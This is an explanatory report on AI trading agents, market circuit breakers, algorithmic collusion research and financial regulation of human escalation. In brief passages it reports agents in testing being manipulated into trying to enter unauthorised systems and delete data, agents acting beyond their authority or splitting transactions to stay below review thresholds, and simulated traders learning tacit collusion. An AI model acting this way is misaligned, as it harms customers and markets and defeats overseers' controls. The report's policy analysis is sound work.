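It begins with a large investor that used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, they accounted for about half of all trading but added only about 200 contracts to their combined holdings.

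At 2:45:28 p.m., the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and then began to recover. No person could have reviewed the situation in that time, but the pause interrupted the loop and gave buyers a moment to return.

By then, many firms' systems for trading individual shares had stopped automatically because prices had moved past preset thresholds, so that traders and risk managers could assess what was happening. Each firm's pause was reasonable and was essentially an escalation, but together the pauses removed so many buyers and sellers that some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' earlier values, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

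The crash is the best real-world evidence that similar triggers at different firms can drain a market of liquidity. It also suggests that briefly pausing the whole market can do less harm than letting each firm stop separately while trading continues.

### Price bands and index halts

Afterwards, US regulators and exchanges introduced price bands for individual shares and tightened the older market-wide halts. For most large companies, the band extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes, and it widens near the close.

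| Trigger | Result |
|---|---|
| A share's quotes stay at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | Trading in that share pauses for five minutes |
| The S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day | All US share trading pauses for 15 minutes |
| It falls 13% | Another 15-minute pause |
| It falls 20% | The market closes for the day |

The pauses at 7% and 13% do not apply late in the afternoon.

During a market-wide halt, nobody can trade against a firm's stale quotes, so waiting for human approval puts no firm at a disadvantage. A fifteen-minute halt also gives a manager enough time to review a few orders, though a reviewer who needs six minutes per case would finish only two.

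### Whether halts calm a market

On 4 January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading pause when the CSI 300 share index rose or fell 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index reached both thresholds that day. On 7 January it reached 5% within about 15 minutes of the opening and 7% almost immediately after trading resumed, so the trading day lasted less than half an hour. The authorities withdrew the mechanism that evening.

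Many observers blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt traps them and so push the price towards the threshold. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, shows how this can arise in a theoretical model. In the model, volatility rises as the price nears the threshold, and the price is more likely to reach that level than it would be without a circuit breaker. China's thresholds were also only two percentage points apart in a volatile market. But investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency and the expected end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so the effect of the halt cannot be separated from theirs.

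The American evidence is mixed. Falls in the S&P 500 triggered the 7% pause on four days in March 2020 but never reached the 13% threshold. The exchanges reviewed these pauses and concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm, although nobody knows what the index would have done without them. On 24 August 2015, by contrast, the price bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Traders who normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds could not do so reliably when some of those shares were paused.

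*How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), by Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath, used detailed Nasdaq data to study trading pauses in individual shares. The pauses interrupted price trends and helped the market find a new price, but volatility and trading costs rose afterwards. Traders also behaved differently when they expected a pause.

A halt therefore seems most useful against a mechanical loop, as in 2010, where a fair price still exists and traders need time to return to it. It does less when investors have real reasons to sell, because those reasons remain when trading resumes. Thresholds should be far enough from ordinary price moves that traders seldom need to think about them.

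AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect because they can continuously calculate how close prices are to a threshold and act within seconds. A firm's own escalation trigger could create the same effect on a smaller scale. If an agent can predict that it will need approval for every sale once the market is down 5%, it has an incentive to sell at 4.9%.

### Whether AI agents will act alike

Regulators worry that AI agents will make such episodes more common. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in June that agents responding similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility during market stress (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). In November, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had raised concerns about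 volatility, collusion and the supply of liquidity. The committee's assessment later that month considered agents at different institutions that react to similar information, according to *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026).

The evidence for the parts of this argument varies widely:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Automated traders can stop together and drain a market | Measured in May 2010, with conventional programs |
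| Different AI models often make the same mistakes | Measured on test questions, not trades |
| Language-model traders with similar prompts trade alike | Simulated |
| AI agents at different firms will amplify a crash | Conjectured |

The simulation results also conflict. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models kept prices close to an asset's fundamental value and, compared with people, produced smaller bubbles and used less varied strategies. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites Federal Reserve experiments in which agents followed the crowd less than human subjects did and relied mostly on their own information. In another study it cites, models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in the text they read, even when it was fake.

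The Federal Reserve result is less reassuring than it sounds. Agents that ignore other traders do not herd in the usual sense, but 100 of them may still sell together if they use the same model to read the same news. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market mechanism that works with random traders may not work when traders' decisions are correlated. Such correlation would also weaken the case for relying on smaller bubbles, since more agents could make the same rare error.

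None of the studies in the survey applies existing statistical measures of herding to AI agents trading live. The Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a simulated market to fill part of this gap. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) uses language models as portfolio managers, and its aims include finding out what makes them behave alike and testing interventions. The project was still under way in June.

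### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Similar agents can also harm a market by trading too little. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates traders who know an asset's true value and learn how aggressively to trade on it. Each trader uses Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of how profitable each action is. The traders cannot communicate and nobody tells them to cooperate, yet they learn to earn more than they would if they competed.

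When a trader buys an asset it knows is underpriced, each purchase pushes the price up and leaves less profit on the next one. Rivals who all buy aggressively compete away profit. In a standard model of this market, two informed traders who colluded would each trade about 25% less than if they competed, and earn 12.5% more. For example, each might buy $530,000 of shares instead of $710,000.

Dou and colleagues found two routes to this restraint. When there is little random trading and prices respond weakly to information, the algorithms learn to deter aggressive trading by punishing it. They trade cautiously until the price moves unexpectedly far, which suggests that somebody has traded aggressively. Then they all trade aggressively for a while, which punishes everyone.

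In other conditions, the restraint comes from a flaw in learning. A large order may lose money because random trades move the price the wrong way. The algorithm then avoids large orders and never learns that they are usually profitable. It keeps placing cautious orders because their results are steadier. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". In both cases, prices contain less information and other investors find it harder to trade.

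The experiment is a proof of concept. All the traders used the same simple algorithm with identical settings, which makes collusion easier but is not strictly necessary for it. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, also objects to the word "collusion" where there is no agreement or intent. The harm to other investors is the same whatever people call it, but the remedy differs because competition law targets agreements, while a flaw in learning calls for a better algorithm.

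*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) provides the closest test with language models. Tran and Yu copy a running simulated market, force one trader in the copy to act more aggressively for one period, and watch whether its rival retaliates. If the rival does not retaliate, nobody is enforcing the restraint.

Their Q-learning traders closed 86% of the gap between competition and a cartel, but when one trader was forced to deviate, its rival never reacted and the deviating trader made an extra profit. This supports the view that the learning flaw was the cause in that market. A small language model trained against copies of itself earned 15% more than competing traders would, and its rival didn't react either. The model had learned a fixed habit, and it traded the same way when it was alone. GPT-5.5, which received instructions but no training for the task, traded at almost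 exactly the competitive level.

In a separate price-setting game, only one of nine untrained language models, GPT-5.2, punished a rival that undercut it. So the evidence that current language models sustain cartels in trading is weak, though Tran and Yu trained only small models.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded significantly more when they could exchange messages, and mixing models from different developers did not always reduce collusion. Reading an agent's reasoning is also an unreliable check. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a pricing experiment in which the model whose written reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level.

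Authority limits are almost useless here because they stop an agent from trading too much, and by that measure a $530,000 order looks safer than a $710,000 one. The forced-deviation test would fit better into certification, where a firm could run its agent against copies of itself and check whether it still competes.

### Who could watch the whole market

No firm can see a shared trigger or a missing competitor in its own records. Breeden asks whether markets need safeguards like circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. AIUC suggests starting more modestly, with institutions and authorities tracking how many firms depend on the same model, data source or agent platform, how much money each agent can move and how fast, and how long errors take to detect and reverse.

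Several organisations could operate such controls, but each would see only part of the market.

| Operator | What it can see | What it could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Every order on its own market | Pause a share or cut off a firm | Orders elsewhere, and which AI model produced them |
| Broker | Its clients' orders | Block or reduce orders | Other brokers' clients |
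| Model vendor | Which firms use a faulty model | Withdraw or restore a version | The firms' positions |
| Supervisor | Whatever firms must report | Require changes or coordinate a halt | Anything since the last report |

A model vendor's kill switch would be the most dangerous to use, because withdrawing a faulty model during trading hours would immediately stop every agent that relied on it, some of them halfway through a hedge. The vendor would need to warn firms first, and the firms would need wind-down plans that do not depend on the model.

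A shared cap on sales by AI agents could cause the rush it was meant to prevent. If all agents together could sell only $1 billion of a company's shares per day, each would have a reason to sell before others used up the allowance. Exchanges already operate trading halts that apply to people and programs alike, which avoids having to decide whose orders count as AI.

Monitoring is easier to justify. ARIA includes a statistic that compares the current mix of agents' actions with the expected mix and falls from 1 towards 0 as the two diverge. In a simulation, it gave a median warning of 65 time steps before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that watched only for prohibited actions. The simulation was designed so that drift began among harmless actions, which favoured the statistic. A sudden crash might give no such warning. ARIA also assumes that every important action passes through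 a control point, but a whole market has no such point.

*Institutional AI* (2026) proposes governing collusion in simulated markets through public rules set above the level of individual agents. In a real market, someone with legal authority would have to enforce those rules, which again suggests a role for supervisors and exchanges.

The most practical first step is for supervisors to collect the models, escalation triggers and timeouts that large firms use, and look for clusters. In the example of the 100 agents, a supervisor who saw that every threshold was 2% could ask the firms to spread them over more than five percentage points, which would break the chain of sales as long as the usual buyers remained. The supervisor would have to keep the thresholds confidential, because a trader who knew them could push the price to the point where the agents sell and profit from the sales.

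## What regulators require, and whether escalation should be compulsory

Supervisors can ask firms to spread out their escalation triggers only if the firms have triggers. As of December 2026, nothing in the table below creates a general duty to hold actions that exceed an agent's limits until a person approves them.

| Rules or guidance | Status | Must a person approve before the agent acts? |
|---|---|---|
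| Financial Stability Board's sound practices | Voluntary | Recommended, at triggers the firm chooses |
| EU trading rules (RTS 6) | Binding | Only to override the firm's own block |
| US Market Access Rule | Binding | No, the broker's systems reject the order |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, due to apply from December 2027 | No, but a person must be able to step in |
| EU data-protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Binding | For some decisions about individuals, unless an exception applies |
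| US bank guidance SR 26-2 | Guidance | It does not cover agents |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | Guidance | It depends on the risk |

### The Financial Stability Board's final guidance

The Financial Stability Board published the final version of its twelve practices on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks. The tenth practice is to keep human oversight in proportion to the risk, complexity and autonomy of each use.

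The board strengthened its advice on agents after the June consultation. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the board now calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. Firms still choose the triggers, so a bank with a single trigger at $50 million could claim to follow the advice. Its supervisor would then have to argue that the figure does not reflect the risk.

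The final report also recommends "least agency", which means giving an agent only the authority and access it needs for its task (葉, 2026, *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險*). An agent that reads invoices and matches them to orders does not need to send payments, so the firm can withhold that ability instead of setting a payment limit and checking it. Each agent should also have a unique identifier, so that records distinguish its actions from those of human users.

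The board dropped the draft's idea that firms should treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". The final text instead warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", Reuters reports. The change is sensible because limits for staff rely on caution and common sense, which an agent may lack. DIGIT describes one of the report's case studies, in which a life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

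The Financial Stability Board's decisions have no legal force under its charter. But its members, which include 71 authorities from 25 jurisdictions according to 葉, can apply its sound practices in their own supervision. The law firm Skadden expected them to do so with the draft practices (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). A bank without escalation triggers would therefore break no international rule, but its supervisor might ask why it has none.

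### The European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Article 26 requires firms that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

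The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. It does not include trading algorithms or lending to companies, and it expressly excludes fraud detection. Article 14 would therefore cover an agent that scores mortgage applicants but not the one that manages the $200 million share portfolio.

Even for credit, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires only that a person be able to intervene, not that a person approve each decision. An agent could therefore refuse a loan in a second and comply. The same article does require human approval when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another biometric. Generally, nobody may act on the match until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

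The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were late.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already applies and comes closer to compulsory escalation. It restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. A lender may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, authorised by law, or based on the applicant's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant can demand human intervention and contest the result, but the human becomes involved only after the lender has refused the application.

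In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore cannot assume that Article 22 of the GDPR is irrelevant just because an employee signs a refusal that the score has already determined. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed relaxing the article's contract exception, so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made it.

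Article 22 protects only individuals. It does not help a small company that loses its overdraft because of an agent's mistake, or investors in a fund whose agent buys the wrong shares.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, firms may generally automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it, and the Information Commissioner's draft test for reviewers addresses whether involvement was meaningful.

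The FCA has preferred to apply its existing rules to AI rather than write new ones. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this as too passive and asked for practical guidance by the end of the year. On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and live testing. On 30 October the regulators for data protection, competition, communications and financial conduct issued a joint statement through their coordinating body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum.

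The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (24 November 2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The wider audience matters because the FCA does not authorise most of the companies that build agents. It has to influence these vendors largely through the banks that buy their products, unless the Treasury designates them as critical to the financial system.

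The UK's strongest tool is personal responsibility. Each main activity at a bank has a named senior manager, whom regulators can penalise if the firm breaks a rule in that area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The manager need not have approved the action or even known about it. This fits a suggestion by Bank of England and Financial Stability Board executives, reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026), that overall accountability matters more than having a person in the loop.

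### The United States, Singapore and Dubai

In April 2026 the US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with SR 26-2. The new guidance covers how banks build, test and monitor quantitative models, but excludes generative and agentic AI because both are changing quickly. It therefore applies to a bank's conventional credit-scoring model but not to an agent that decides what to do with the score.

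Banks' general duty to operate safely still applies despite the gap. Stanley (2026) makes this point in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, discussing the regulators' signal that definitive guidance would be impractical. The Federal Reserve seems unlikely to issue more detailed requirements soon. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, has called on regulators to scale back oversight requirements for smaller institutions, according to Randall (2026) in *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*. Bowman also chairs the Financial Stability Board committee that the industry addressed its comments on the draft to, which may help explain why the board avoided anything prescriptive.

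FINRA's rules apply to brokers whatever technology they use, so a firm must supervise an agent's activity as it would any other part of its business. The risks listed in FINRA's 2026 oversight report include agents that act without human validation or beyond the user's intended authority. The report suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the loop and how to restrict what agents do, but it creates no new duties. In 2023 the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology, but it withdrew them in June 2025. Those rules would not have required escalation either.

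In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions that would cover AI agents. A firm would rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it, and apply stronger controls, including human oversight, to higher-rated uses. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses the firm's risk. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* distinguishes an agent's capability and access from its intended authority, but expressly creates no supervisory requirements.

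### Who is liable

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot pay damages or a fine. Courts have decided few cases about agents built on language models. Liability will probably be determined by older rules about automated systems and payments, and will probably depend on whether the agent stayed within its limits.

A firm that deploys an agent is normally bound by what the agent does inside its limits. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A bad price seldom releases the firm from a trade. In 2017 a fault at the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led to trades with B2C2, a market maker, at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2 sued, and Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the ruling against Quoine in 2020. To decide whether B2C2 had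 knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew and intended, since the program only followed fixed instructions. That reasoning is harder to apply to an agent that works out its own steps.

When an agent acts *outside its limits*, who bears the loss depends largely on whether the other side knew about them. If the portfolio agent gets an $800,000 order past a faulty gate, the broker cannot see the internal $500,000 limit, and the firm will probably have to pay for the shares. US law on business payments shows how disclosure could change this. A bank that follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure can usually charge the customer even for a fraudulent payment, but it must also comply with the customer's written instructions restricting which payments it accepts. A company that has instructed its bank in writing to accept at most $5,000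 per payment therefore has a much better claim to a refund of a $50,000 payment than one that kept the limit in its own software.

Consumers' position is less certain. US rules limit their losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, but generally not when they gave someone else access to the account and that person misused it. Regulators have not settled whether an agent that exceeds its instructions should be treated more like a thief or like a person the consumer gave access to. Foveal Risk Advisory, a consultancy, asked the Financial Stability Board to help develop guidance on this question. The consultancy also wants institutions to record what the consumer authorised, and consumers to be able to contest charges that an agent initiated.

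Once a person approves an action, the firm has a weaker argument that it never authorised it. Approval by three people did not make Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders easier to recover. A judge ruled in 2021 that lenders could keep about $500 million of it, and Citibank won only on appeal in 2022. Approval also does not protect the firm from its regulator. Regulators fined Citigroup's broker over the $444 billion basket, even though a trader had clicked through the warnings.

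Approval can also move blame within the firm. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system can be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. A reviewer with 78 cases a day is in this position. The vendor that supplied the model may have limited its liability by contract. The EU's new product-liability rules, which take effect on 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but they compensate individuals for harm such as injury or damaged property, not for purely financial loss.

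### The case for a legal duty

A firm that applies the cost rule for escalation counts only its own losses. Suppose a lending agent wrongly refuses an applicant. The lender loses $500 of profit, and the applicant loses $5,000, perhaps because a house purchase falls through. A review costs $10 and catches 60% of errors.

| Whose loss counts | Error rate above which review is worthwhile |
|---|---|
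| The lender's only | $10 ÷ (0.6 × $500) = 3.3% |
| The lender's and the applicant's | $10 ÷ (0.6 × $5,500) = 0.3% |

If the true error rate is 1%, reviews would prevent more harm than they cost, but a lender that considers only its own finances would skip them. This is the best economic argument for making reviews compulsory. It applies to harm to customers and other firms, but not to a firm losing its own money on a bad trade, unless the loss could spread.

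The argument for compulsory escalation is stronger when harm is irreversible, because compensation arrives late or not at all. A court can award an applicant money two years later, but it usually cannot return a lost house. A victim who does not know that an agent made a mistake will not make a claim.

Supporters also offer a less persuasive argument, that a named approver makes it clear who decided. The UK's senior managers already answer for actions they never saw, and they have the power to change the limits, the staffing and the software, whereas a junior reviewer can usually change only the case on the screen.

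Competition could also weaken voluntary limits. A broker that reviews fewer orders is faster and cheaper, so its rivals may feel forced to do the same. Something similar happened before the SEC's Market Access Rule made pre-trade checks mandatory. Some brokers let customers send orders straight to exchanges without checks, because the checks took time. The research firm Aite Group estimated in 2009 that such "naked access" made up 38% of US share trading. Brokers that wanted to keep their checks risked losing customers who traded at high speed.

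There is little sign of such a race with agents so far. Hardly any firms in the UK regulators' October survey had agents with broad autonomy, although no law stopped them. But firms may loosen their limits as agents become more reliable and the savings grow. It is easier to set a minimum standard before many businesses depend on practices it would forbid.

### The case against, and the replies

The financial industry's main objection is about proportionality. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) wants the board's practices to remain principles-based and opposes turning them into prescriptive rules. JPMorgan Chase wants a "risk-based and scalable approach". The bank's own practices include escalation, limits on delegated authority and ways for people to override agents, so the dispute is mostly over who sets the limits, not whether to escalate.

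The cost of compulsory escalation depends almost entirely on where the threshold is set. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and each review takes six minutes, reviewing everything would take 1,000 hours, a full day's work for 125 people. Reviewing 1% would take ten hours. A law that set the threshold too low could make most agents pointless, and no single number suits everyone. A $10,000 threshold would constantly interrupt a bank's treasury but let an agent empty many households' savings without review.

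A published threshold also encourages people to stay just below it. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress made it a crime to split deposits to avoid these reports because so many customers were doing it. An AI agent can split transactions to stay below a threshold much faster than a person can.

A law can avoid fixed amounts by requiring each firm to set its own escalation triggers, justify them by the loss that it and its customers could bear, and count cumulative totals. The EU's trading rules already take roughly this form. But a careless firm can write a plausible justification for a very high limit, so the duty's effectiveness depends on how well supervisors check the justifications.

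A second objection is that a legal duty would produce approvals without scrutiny. Reviewers already miss many errors, and a firm that needs approvals to satisfy the law has a reason to make approving quick. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 such policies. He argued that the evidence shows people often cannot provide the oversight these policies rely on, and that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. Green would instead require an agency, before deploying an algorithm, to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

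The same proposal suggests a reply for finance. A duty could allow an agent to operate only if the firm shows how well its reviewers perform, for example by measuring how many planted errors they catch. A firm whose reviewers catch only 10% could not meet this duty with approvals alone. It would have to improve the review, lower the hard limits or withdraw the agent. This would cost more than obtaining a signature, and the burden would be heaviest for small banks, which again raises the question of whether the duty is proportionate.

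Opponents also warn that business would move to countries or markets with looser rules. This can happen quickly, as it did after Sweden doubled its tax on share trading through Swedish brokers in 1986. Steven Umlauf, in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock Market* (1993), found that 60% of trading in the eleven most active Swedish shares moved to London. Britain's tax on share purchases has lasted much better, partly because it applies to shares in British companies wherever they are traded.

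A duty to escalate should depend on where the customer or market is. The GDPR protects people in the EU even if the lender's computers are elsewhere, and the Market Access Rule covers anyone who reaches a US exchange through a broker. Traders did not abandon American exchanges when that rule ended naked access. Such rules work less well where close substitutes trade elsewhere, as with cryptocurrencies and some derivatives. International agreement would help. Two industry groups, the Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers (2026), asked the Financial Stability Board to promote more consistent rules across countries, though consistent rules could also be weak.

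Some advocates of stronger rules doubt that firm-level duties are enough. The US advocacy group Better Markets told the board that practices for individual firms are "structurally ill-suited" to risks that appear only in the aggregate. Its example is the cryptocurrency crash of October 2025, which it says led to about $19.3 billion of forced sales and wiped out 1.6 million accounts within an hour. Crypto exchanges automatically close loss-making leveraged positions, so the crash is evidence about simultaneous selling rather than AI agents. Still, requiring each trader to get human approval would not have stopped those sales, and requiring the exchanges to get it could have left lenders unpaid.

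### A narrower duty

The arguments for compulsory escalation are strongest where an error would harm someone outside the firm and be hard to reverse, and weakest where the firm mainly risks its own money or the action cannot wait.

| Action | Who bears most of the harm | Case for a legal duty to escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an individual a loan | The applicant | Strong |
| Sending a customer's savings to a new payee | The customer | Strong, if the payment is large for that customer |
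| Placing a large order for a client's fund | The client | Moderate, since hard limits can cap the loss |
| Trading with the firm's own capital | The firm, unless it is large enough to endanger others | Weak, since capital rules and hard limits already apply |
| Updating a market maker's quotes | The firm | None, since a person cannot keep up |

For payments, regulators can make firms bear losses instead of prescribing human review. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending them money, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost equally. The requirement doesn't make anyone approve each payment, but it gives both firms a financial reason to hold suspicious ones. In the cost rule, the customer's loss becomes part of the firm's own costs, and the firm can choose the cheapest way to prevent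 it, whether that is a person, a delay or better software. Regulators could extend the same approach to mistakes by payment agents.

A right to compensation would work poorly for loan refusals. A customer who loses £20,000 notices and makes a claim, but a refused applicant rarely knows whether the decision was wrong, and no one can calculate what the loan would have been worth to them. Requiring a person to review refusals before they take effect would therefore help borrowers more. Lenders would usually have time for this, since most applications can wait until the next day.
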